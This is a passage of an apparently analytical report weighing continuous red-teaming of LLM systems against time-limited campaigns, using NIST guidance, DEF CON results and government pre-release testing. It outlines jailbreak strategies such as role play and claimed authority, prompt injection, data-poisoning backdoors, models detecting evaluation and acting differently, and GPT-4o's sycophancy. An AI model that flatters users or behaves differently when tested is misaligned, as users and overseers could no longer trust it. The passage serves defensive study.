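Other parts of the outline explain why repeated testing cannot produce certainty. The combinations of components and situations that an organisation might want to evaluate multiply quickly, so with limited time and money, evaluators can examine only a sample. Their findings about systems based on large language models will often be probabilities. Knowledge is also split along the supply chain. The developer who understands the model may not know how a retailer uses it, and the retailer has little insight into the model despite knowing its own customers.

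NIST declined to prescribe methods because they are changing too fast to standardise. Industry welcomed this. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, praised the choice of an overarching framework over prescriptive methods. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a standard that supports innovation and competitiveness as well as technical rigour. Many members of both groups would have to carry out any test that a standard prescribed, so they have an interest in keeping the standard general.

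Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was more critical. In *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), it also commended the decision to avoid prescriptive methods but objected that NIST had forced all evaluation into the categories of TEVV. It argued that, in practice, benchmarks are used to compare models, while safety evaluations stress a system in adversarial or high-risk conditions. It asked for worked examples of dynamic evaluation and of detecting contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. If testers rerun the same tests, a contaminated model may have learned the answers without becoming any safer.

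### Monitoring deployed systems

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft set of practices, AI 800-2, with comments due by 31 March 2026. That month NIST also published AI 800-4, a final report on AI systems after deployment.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what makes it hard to monitor an AI system in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report surveys the problems but gives little guidance on how to solve them.

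The authors define monitoring more broadly than usual, as any kind of measurement after deployment, including evaluation. They divide it into six categories:

| Category | Question | Example for the retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it still apply the returns policy correctly? |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | How often does the order lookup time out? |
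| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its answers good? | Do customers realise that they are talking to a machine? |
| Security | Where is the system open to attack and misuse? | Can a fake courier still get an address? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Does it keep chats for longer than privacy law allows? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system benefit people more widely? | Do some groups of customers get worse outcomes? |

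Red-teaming a live system would fit into the security row.

Rao and colleagues say that organisations need to supplement tests before release with repeated TEVV afterwards. One reason is that the same input can produce different outputs, so a single test proves little. Another is that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in real use. A red team that attacks the live service, or a close copy of it, is more likely to see its normal behaviour than one that works in an obvious test environment.

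Workshop participants also gave reasons why organisations don't do this. Monitoring costs money, especially when people have to review the results, and qualified staff are hard to find. Suppliers release new versions faster than their customers can check them. Logs contain personal information, which limits who may read or share them. One participant complained that organisations can take months to approve even a study exempt from the rules on human subjects. Competition makes these problems worse, since customers may not pay for monitoring and companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. The remarks are anonymous, and the report doesn't measure how common each problem is, but they suggest that organisations will often put other priorities ahead of voluntary advice to test "regularly".

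Three years after the AI RMF advised regular testing, NIST was still asking how often to test. Rao and colleagues' open questions include how often to monitor systems and how to balance automated and human checks.

### The TEVV-Athlon draft

NIST next proposed a method for designing evaluations. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced an initial public draft, AI 200-2, on 7 August 2026, and the agency took comments until 6 October. The method's four stages lead from an organisation's objectives to an assessment tailored to its needs. NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon, presumably because it combines several events, as a decathlon does.

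An assessment consists of Events, Tools and Blocks. The organisation puts the system through Events and applies Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST illustrates the approach with an example assessment and gives practical advice on carrying one out.

The retailer might start with the objective that customers never see one another's orders. It could then choose two Events, an afternoon of attacks by outside testers and a week of ordinary use by staff. Its Tools might include a questionnaire for the staff and a program that searches the assistant's answers for addresses. One Block could cover leaks of personal data and another wrongful refusals, because an assistant that refused to discuss any order would meet the objective but be useless to customers. The retailer would have to judge the results together, as NIST did in the ARIA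 pilot.

The draft is meant to work for everything from simple statistical models to agents, which are systems that take actions as well as producing text. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) recommends it to business leaders who rely on checklists. But this flexibility means that two retailers that each design their own assessment can't easily compare results, and a buyer can't tell from the name alone whether an assessment was demanding.

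On timing, NIST says only that organisations can apply the framework "as needed".

### Super intelligence and the latest drafts

The TEVV-Athlon announcement still refers to AI, but by October 2026 NIST was using "super intelligence", or SI, instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which published the monitoring report in March and was originally the US AI Safety Institute, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Other agencies have also adopted the term, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which now has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

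The new name can mislead readers because philosophers and AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a machine that far surpasses people at nearly everything, which NIST's usage doesn't imply. In a joint publication with two other agencies, NIST defines an SI agent as an SI system that can take in information and act on its own towards a specified goal, typically a generative model with software that gives it tools. The retailer's assistant fits that description once it can look up orders and issue refunds by itself. Anyone looking for NIST's guidance should search for both "AI" and "SI".

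*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint publication by NIST, NSA and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies advise using both people and SI systems to red-team the controls on such agents before relying on those controls. They advise using SI systems for this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

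On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released SP 2400-102, a draft taxonomy of attacks, with comments due by 18 December. The previous edition, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), appeared in March 2025 as AI 100-2. The new draft concentrates on attacks against agents and on ways to reduce the damage. NIST classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the lifecycle stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

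A red team can use such a classification to find gaps in its coverage. In the courier attack on the retailer's assistant, the attacker strikes after deployment, wants private data, can only type messages and knows nothing about the system's internals. If all the retailer's stored attacks fit that description, the red team has not yet tested an attack by someone who can edit the help articles, or by a former employee who knows the assistant's instructions. NIST intends the shared vocabulary to inform other standards and future practice guides. A new edition is also one reason to review a test plan, since a plan from early 2025 may contain few attacks on agents.

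### How often NIST expects organisations to test

NIST's guidance on how often to test has become firmer since 2023, but no more exact. The AI RMF advises regular testing of AI systems in general. The Generative AI Profile applies that advice to adversarial testing, and it remains NIST's clearest final guidance on how often to do it. An organisation that follows the profile will attack its system before release, at regular intervals, and after changes such as fine-tuning or a new use. The profile calls for continuous monitoring in some cases, such as suppliers' systems, but only for "regular" adversarial testing.

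The organisation decides how long the interval is, as in the AI RMF. It also decides which of the four kinds of red team to use and how large a change must be to require a new round.

There is a fair case for leaving these decisions open, because systems differ in how much harm they can do and a fixed interval could encourage a company to wait for the next scheduled test even when something has just changed. NIST also lacks the evidence to choose a number, which Rao and colleagues effectively acknowledge by treating cadence as unsettled. The drawback is that the people who choose the interval often have to pay for the tests and meet the launch dates. Their choice will be easier to defend if they write down the interval, the reasons for it and the events that would bring the next round forward, so that someone outside the project can challenge them.

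## The case for continuous red-teaming

NIST lets each organisation decide how often to test. Advocates of continuous red-teaming want frequent testing with no end date, for four reasons: systems change after they are tested, attackers learn, a test before release can't reproduce real use, and findings help only if they reach developers while they can still change the system. These advocates include red-teamers at Microsoft and OpenAI, academic researchers, and many companies that sell the service.

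### The system changes after the test

A test result applies only to the model version that the testers attacked, and the provider of a rented model can change it without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that use AI, contrasts this with ordinary software, which keeps passing a test until someone changes the code. The strategy therefore rejects treating evaluation as "a release gate run once before deployment".

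*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of nine companies that offer their models through APIs, provides good evidence that such updates happen. The model name deepseek-chat stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the nine companies published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety report. Eight kept public changelogs, but only two of the nine flagged safety-relevant changes. Companies can also alter filters, retrieval or hidden instructions without changing the model. The study covers what companies disclose, so it can't show how often an undisclosed change made a model easier to attack.

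In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tested seven of Anthropic's Claude models from the customer's side, using 25 programming prompts. A database function written by one model passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so the difference may have been chance. Either explanation is a reason to test more than once, because the first result was either out of date within a day or weak evidence from the start.

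Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change trigger requirements for providers. A large shift in what a model can do or refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation, and a change to a component, such as a filter or a tool, would require disclosure. The retailer could also use the drift check, which works even if the developer doesn't announce a change.

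### How long a flaw stays hidden

A short calculation shows how much the interval between tests matters. Suppose a flaw appears at a random moment, tests come every *T* days, and each test finds the flaw with probability *d*. On average, half an interval passes before the first test. The average number of tests needed is 1/*d*, so the testers miss the flaw 1/*d* − 1 times on average, and each miss costs another *T* days. The mean time to discovery is therefore

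T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

The values of *d* in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Schedule | *T* (days) | *d* | Mean time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual campaign by experts | 365 | 0.9 | 223 days |
| Quarterly campaign by experts | 91 | 0.9 | 56 days |
| Monthly round by two testers | 30 | 0.5 | 45 days |
| Nightly automated run | 1 | 0.02 | 50 days |
| Nightly run that cannot see the flaw | 1 | 0 | Never |

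The nightly run misses the flaw 98 times out of 100 but still finds it, on average, more than four times as fast as the annual campaign. Hiring better experts would barely help the campaign, because even one that never missed anything would take half a year on average. The nightly run keeps its advantage until *d* falls below about 0.0045, or one success in 220 nights. It takes 50 nights on average to find the flaw, but there is a 36% chance that it still hasn't found it by then.

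The formula also shows the value of triggering a test when the model is updated. If an update creates the flaw and the annual experts start work that same day, they have a nine in ten chance of finding it at once. If they miss it, it remains for at least a year, so the average delay is about 41 days. That is shorter than the nightly run's average, but it depends on somebody telling the retailer about the update.

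The weak point is the assumption that the tests are independent, meaning that a miss tonight doesn't affect the chance of success tomorrow. A program that sends the same 300 messages every night to an unchanged assistant mostly repeats one test. The model's random variation makes the runs differ a little, but if none of the messages resembles the working attack, *d* is zero and the program never finds the flaw.

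Suppose the program has a 0.04 probability of finding each of half the flaws on any given night and cannot find the other half at all. It would find the first half in about 25 days on average and never find the second, although its average *d* is still 0.02, which would imply an average of 50 days. The annual campaign would find both kinds in an average of 223 days, so an organisation that replaced it with the nightly run would find some flaws sooner but miss the others permanently. Campaigns have a milder version of this problem, since a firm that overlooked a flaw last year may well overlook it again.

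Varying the attacks should help. *CART* (2026) describes an automated method that uses the result of each test to help choose the next. On every system with a baseline, it found more failures than replaying a fixed set of attacks did, and the difference was largest in tests of agents. The researchers caution that these results don't estimate failure rates in real use. Choosing attacks adaptively makes repeated runs less alike, but it doesn't guarantee that *d* rises above zero for every flaw.

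### Attackers learn

A system that never changed would still need new tests if its attackers improved. Microsoft's AI red team makes this argument in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations. The last is that "the work of securing AI systems will never be complete".

The case for continuous red-teaming starts from an old assumption in computer security, that an attacker with enough resources can eventually get into any system. Theoretical and experimental work suggests that language models are no exception. The defender therefore aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

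Suppose a fraudster values her time at $20 an hour and wants a $50 refund from the retailer's assistant. If she needs four hours to talk the assistant into it, the attempt costs her $80 and isn't worth making. If someone then publishes a method that takes twenty minutes, the cost falls to about $7, although the retailer has changed nothing. She could also reuse her own method, so even four hours of work would pay off by the second refund. The cost stays high only if the retailer finds and blocks each method before many people have used it.

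Microsoft's experience suggests that attackers don't need very advanced techniques. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, and that handwritten jailbreaks spread much more widely on online forums. Ordinary software can also become vulnerable as it ages. In one operation, the team found that a video application was open to a well-known type of attack because it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program.

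Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, in which a team attacks the system, mitigates what it finds and attacks again. Microsoft used such cycles on its Phi-3 language models. Because a mitigation can introduce a new risk, they also recommend purple teaming, which applies attack and defence continually. They think this "may be more effective" than a single round, but they don't present a comparison. They hope that prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, a memory error that plagued software in the early 2000s and that layered defences have since largely contained. If they are right, red-teaming would still need to continue but should become less urgent.

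OpenAI reasons similarly about Atlas, its browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company expects adversaries to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. It continually searches for new attacks and uses them to train the agent and improve its other safeguards, which should make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". The search found strategies that OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign had not. OpenAI gives no figures for how much more an attack now costs.

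The economic argument would be much weaker if a fixed set of guardrails could stop an adaptive attacker. Researchers have used both proofs and experiments to study whether one can.

### A test before release can't reproduce real use

Testers have to choose in advance which situations to try, so they can miss failures that occur only in other situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. It concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure.

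One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in the company's standard evaluations and that a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead, starting the release on a Thursday. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

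This case supports monitoring real use more than it supports constant attacks. The model flattered users without being tricked into it, and monitoring exposed the problem. The failure also seems to have been partly one of judgement, since testers had voiced unease before release and OpenAI overruled them.

The argument does apply to red-teaming where the live system has parts that a test version lacks. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, compare four kinds of access that a company can give its testers, from an early model without mitigations to the finished product. Only the product in use fully represents the safeguards that an attacker would meet, including how the company enforces its policies and responds to abuse it detects. But by then users have access too. The retailer's outside testers might conclude before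 launch that the assistant is easy to defraud, unaware that the payments department blocks any account with three refunds in a week. They might also assume that the block works when it doesn't.

The best reply is to include real use in the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes the openings of past conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model write the next response to each. Auditors then check the responses for misbehaviour, so developers can forecast how often the model will misbehave and compare the forecast with what happens after release. The retailer could do this with its old chats before accepting a new version of the rented model.

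This only partly closes the gap. A first release has no earlier conversations to draw on, and old conversations won't contain jailbreaks invented since. Tool use is the hardest case, because a faithful simulation may have to reconstruct whatever the tools could read or change. A retailer replaying a chat about a late parcel, for example, would have to restore its order database to its state on that day. The method also depends on a steady supply of records from live systems, so an organisation that uses it is already doing part of what advocates of continuous testing want.

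### Findings have to reach the builders in time

Red-teaming makes a system safer only if someone changes it in response, and some changes become much harder as the work goes on. Majumdar and colleagues trace many failures to decisions made long before anyone wrote code, so their seven stages of red-teaming start at inception. At the design stage, the retailer can decide that the assistant may look up only the logged-in customer's orders. After launch, the same decision might mean rebuilding the connection to the order database and retesting everything that relies on it.

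Their proposal also says that a weakness in the model should prompt a new look at the risks of the whole system, and that knowledge of how people use the system should determine what the testers try on the model. If a tester discovers that the retailer's model treats any message that looks like a courier's notice as genuine, the team should ask where else such notices enter the system, perhaps through the customer-service inbox. At deployment, the red team would test whether staff can undo a failed update while part of the service keeps running. At retirement, it would consider whether people will wrongly expect the replacement to have the same abilities and limits.

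Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not report a trial of it, and they acknowledge that coordinating so many teams and stages is difficult. The argument also supports early testing more strongly than endless testing. Ahmad and colleagues describe campaigns whose findings reached developers in time to act on them. External testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a way round the defences against sexual content, which the company strengthened before release. Testers of GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, which led to new safeguards and a new evaluation.

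Ahmad and colleagues note that findings from an unfinished model may be obsolete once the developers have improved it or added safeguards. This is less of a problem for a continuous programme, which will test the later versions as well. If there is only one campaign, delaying it makes the findings less likely to become obsolete, but waiting too long leaves no time to act on them.

### False alarms and cost

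The most common practical objection is that constant testing produces more alarms than people can investigate. Majumdar and colleagues warn that false positives from monitoring systems lead to alert fatigue, in which staff stop taking alarms seriously and may overlook a real one. Chishti and colleagues describe the same problem with test thresholds, where strict ones cause false alarms and lenient ones miss serious failures.

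If the retailer ran 300 attacks a night and the grading program wrongly reported a failure 1% of the time, staff would get three false alarms a night, or nearly 1,100 a year. Investigating them at fifteen minutes each would take about 270 hours, almost seven working weeks. The run needs 50 nights on average to find one real flaw, and in that time staff would investigate 150 false alarms.

Advocates can answer that much of this is avoidable. Staff can group duplicate alarms and rerun an attack before calling anyone. Chishti and colleagues run each test several times and set separate thresholds for separate risks. In their example, a single security violation or formatting error would block an update, but backend code could fail a few non-mandatory tests. Stricter confirmation reduces false alarms, but it also hides real flaws, which lowers *d* in the earlier formula. If an attack works half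 the time and staff investigate only when it succeeds twice in a row, they will dismiss it three times out of four.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. Ahmad and colleagues describe expert red-teaming as expensive and slow to organise, and doubt that organisations with fewer resources can do it at scale. They propose turning the experts' findings into automated evaluations that are quick and cheap to repeat. Microsoft's team came to rely on automation because it had too many products to test by hand, though Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that people must still set priorities and judge difficult answers. The software needn't cost much. According to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), the open-source edition of Promptfoo, a popular tool, is free for up to 10,000 probes a month, enough for the retailer's 300 a night. The larger expense is paying people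 to read the results and fix the system.

Red-teaming can harm testers psychologically, through repeated exposure to disturbing material and the habit of thinking like an attacker. On a standing team, that exposure has no end date. Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to step away when they need to. Automation can reduce how much of the material people have to read, but the hardest cases still go to a human.

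### Advocates with something to sell

Many of the most vocal advocates make money from continuous testing. *AI Security Is Never Finished*, by the security company Check Point, recommends a repeating loop with both scheduled and triggered tests. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3Cs of AI Red Teaming* argues for continuous testing and describes the company's own red-teaming product. Agent Security Index names six vendors whose managed platforms include continuous red-teaming for agents. Majumdar also has a commercial connection to the AI company Vijil.

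These companies have a reason to exaggerate how quickly a test result goes out of date, because they usually earn more from a subscription than from a single engagement, but that doesn't make their premises false. Abraham and Bucknall's evidence of changing models comes from researchers who don't appear to be selling a testing service, and anyone can check the exposure calculation. Vendors' estimates of how many flaws their products find deserve more caution, since the benefit of a nightly run depends heavily on *d*.

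In *Red teaming agentic AI*, the vendor Adversa AI concedes that the alternative, manual testing by an outside firm, works well for checks before launch, independent review of a major release and sensitive scenarios that need specially designed attacks. It adds that customers and regulators value a third-party report.

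## The case for time-limited campaigns

A red-teaming campaign with an end date has advantages that are hard to reproduce in a continuous programme. The system can stay the same while people test it. Results arrive in time for a decision, specialists can take part without changing jobs, and outsiders can report what they found and leave. Public events and government tests of advanced models have often been time-limited.

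### A frozen target

During a campaign, an organisation can freeze the system so that everyone attacks the same version. Suppose the retailer picks 1,000 attacks at random from a large collection, and all of them fail against one version of its assistant. By a statistical rule of thumb, if none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The retailer can therefore conclude that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the collection would work. If the assistant changes nine times during testing, each of the ten versions gets only 100 attacks, and the limit for the current version rises to about 3%. Neither limit applies to attacks outside the collection.

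The retailer can freeze its own instructions and help articles, but it can freeze the rented model only if the developer offers a version that stays the same.

Fixed targets also let testers compare successive campaigns. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, measures how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. According to Computer Weekly, that time rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models, although AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time also depends on the testers' skill, which has presumably improved with practice, so the figures probably understate how much harder the task has become.

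### A result in time for the decision

The retailer has to decide by a particular day whether to launch its assistant, and evidence that arrives a month later can't inform that decision. Developers of advanced models have the same problem. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that outside testers can still find problems after a launch, but too late for their findings to change the safeguards before release. A deadline also gives managers a reason to free engineers to answer the testers' questions and fix the problems they find, whereas an open-ended programme lets them keep postponing difficult fixes.

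However, a timely result doesn't necessarily influence the decision to release a model. Testers found problematic behaviour in all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model, though some of the models were already public. The tests did lead developers to propose or make other changes.

### Experts and outsiders

Some tests need people who are hard to find. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen, a company needs a biologist with the right experience, who probably has a full-time job elsewhere. Getting two weeks of that person's time is easier than hiring them. In April 2026, the biosecurity group SecureBio assessed two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in eight days, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Expert campaigns can also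 be much longer. Two of the exercises in Feffer and colleagues' review lasted six or seven months before release.

The retailer could hire a former fraud investigator for two weeks and keep her successful attacks as regression tests for the rest of the year, but it would lose her judgement when she left.

Outsiders hired for a fixed assignment can also more easily stay independent of the company. A permanent tester depends on the company for a salary and may come to share the developers' view of which risks matter. Feffer and colleagues suspect that conflicts of interest may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked. They also cite a survey of staff at leading AI labs, in which 98% agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

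An outside firm that hopes for next year's contract isn't fully independent either, and external teams often can't stop a release. Embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside an AI company for longer than a typical campaign, are one attempt to combine independence with closer knowledge of the system.

### Rules of engagement

A campaign starts with written rules and ends with a report, so each side can check whether the other did what it promised. Sinha and colleagues list the duties each side owes the other, and the table applies their list to the retailer and an outside team.

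| Matter | The retailer's duty | The testers' duty |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | State which attackers to imitate, which risks come first and what the report must contain | Use past experience to improve the plan, then keep to it |
| Legal protection | Promise not to pursue testers who act in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed bounds |
| Publication | Allow the testers to publish flaws after a grace period | Follow the agreed disclosure policy |
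| Warning others | Settle who tells the model's developer about a flaw, and keep the testers informed | Tell the developer if that is their job, and otherwise consider following up |

The last row matters because a flaw in the rented model could affect every other business that uses it. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

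In a time-limited campaign, the two sides can agree on the rules once, for a system that both can describe. A continuous programme can also have rules, but somebody has to revise them whenever the assistant gets a new tool or a new kind of user.

### DEF CON 2023

The best-known public campaign is the challenge at DEF CON in August 2023, which lasted two and a half days. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with the models. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations in which they thought they had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702. The success rate was therefore 42% of submissions but 15% of all conversations, so a rate quoted from the event is unclear unless it specifies which of these it uses.

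Many of the successful strategies were simple. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary of the organisers' report, lists role play, requests for a story and speaking with authority on a subject among those that worked. These are hard to tell apart from ordinary use, and the organisers concluded that innocent users may also lead a model into telling them what they want to hear. The retailer's assistant, for example, could promise a refund because a customer sounds certain of being owed one.

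The event was less useful for comparing the eight models. The organisers did not label the responses by developer, and some developers supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied a model with extra layers of protection around it. NIST had a similar difficulty in its ARIA pilot, where each application did a different task.

Later organisers chose narrower targets. In the next DEF CON challenge, participants looked for flaws in a language model that were missing from its model card, a document describing what the model should do. One of the winners describes the challenge in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages in late 2024. Companies have also run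 such campaigns. Anthropic, for example, has held invited and public tests of its classifiers.

### Government tests before release

Government testers can work quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of the model's hacking ability. AISI, the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, released its findings six days later, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

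Testers often have to work quickly. The table shows how long AISI and two non-government groups spent testing new models, based on miclchen's list.

| Model | Outside testers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About one week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Eight days |

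A week can be long enough to find a serious flaw. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But a week without a finding would be weak evidence of safety, especially if the testers spent part of it learning how the system works.

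Access matters as well as time. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The US centre then called CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, which under certain conditions let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed those two within one business day. The firm also attributes more sophisticated discoveries and faster fixes to sustained engagement, which is evidence for repeated work with the same testers over a single short visit.

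#### The American 30-day framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asking agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

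Thirty days is much longer than most of the tests in the table, but it is a maximum. Outsiders also can't judge how well the government uses the time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August. The White House had still not published the text the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

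The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency has authority over both the standard and the decision on which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they don't rely on developers for money. Using these assessors would add time, which is a drawback in a campaign of at most 30 days.

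#### Access that depends on an invitation

Voluntary testing can stop for reasons unrelated to safety. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

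AISI also reportedly had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. This weakens the argument from independence, because a company can decline to invite outsiders back even if they may be free to criticise it.

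### Exercises against tampering

Most of these campaigns test what a user can get out of a finished model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose exercises to guard against people who secretly change the model itself. An attacker might slip text into the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one, even in a model with 13 billion parameters.

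They want the US government to fund two kinds of periodic exercises. In one, teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' training data, computers and development systems. In the other, specialist security firms would start with some level of access and try to sabotage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Few teams are good at both, so separate exercises let each team do the work it is skilled at.

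This work suits a bounded exercise because an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. The security firms would attack isolated copies instead, though this is less realistic. They would start with full access, knowledge of the defences and plenty of time, then gradually lose these advantages in later rounds. This would show how strong the defences must be for the defenders to detect and block an attack.

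The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year it could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts or those designated as critical infrastructure. The results would be classified, but companies would share anonymised lessons.

The precedent for time-limited campaigns is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. The defences proved inadequate, and Banerjee and Aarne credit the findings with leading to what became US Cyber Command. A single exercise can evidently persuade leaders they have a problem, but one precedent from ordinary computer security can't show how often to repeat an exercise on AI. Banerjee and Aarne are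 unsure how to test poisoning at the earliest stage of training, because later training may remove the planted behaviour.

### Critics of red-teaming at any pace

Some critics doubt that red-teaming achieves much, whether or not it has an end date. Feffer and colleagues found that exercises varied so much in purpose, access and reporting that treating them as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without making them safer. Only three of the six exercises they examined led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour, and no organiser disclosed the full cost. But the researchers don't want companies to give up red-teaming, because every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

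Their remedy is a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. These include which version the team will attack, which guardrails are already in place, what counts as success, whether there is a time limit, who may read the report and who must fix the problems. The list suits a campaign well because a campaign has a clear beginning and end. In a continuous programme, some of the answers change with every update, and a company can more easily claim to be "always testing" without saying what it tested. The list helps outsiders only if the organisers publish their answers, including which risks they knowingly left out.

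A campaign may cover risks less well than continuous testing. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of risk because harmful answers were easy to produce. At DEF CON, participants held 2,350 conversations about extracting a hidden credit card number but only 191 about overcorrection, where an attempt to avoid bias leads a model to treat a minority group differently. The reason isn't clear from the organisers' figures, and participants may simply have found the credit card task more fun. A campaign's organisers can reduce the problem by assigning testers to neglected topics, while a standing team can come back to those topics later.

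Singh and colleagues raise a different objection in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. From interviews and their observation of three public events, they concluded that such events let the public evaluate systems companies have already built, but not shape systems still in development. They also ask whose interests red-teaming protects. The retailer might give testers a brief that covers many ways it could lose money on refunds but leaves out customers who can't get a refund they are owed.

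A campaign just before launch doesn't solve this, however good its report. A continuous programme that starts at the design stage could, but only if the retailer consults customers while it can still change the plan. The retailer could also hold a short exercise at that stage, where customers discuss what the assistant should be able to see and do. For this objection, when people take part and how much influence they have matter more than whether the testing is continuous or time-limited.

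### When the report is out of date

The main objection to campaigns is that the final report may describe a system that no longer exists. This can happen even before release. After AISI developed its jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The campaign probably made the model safer, but its best-documented result applied to an earlier configuration.

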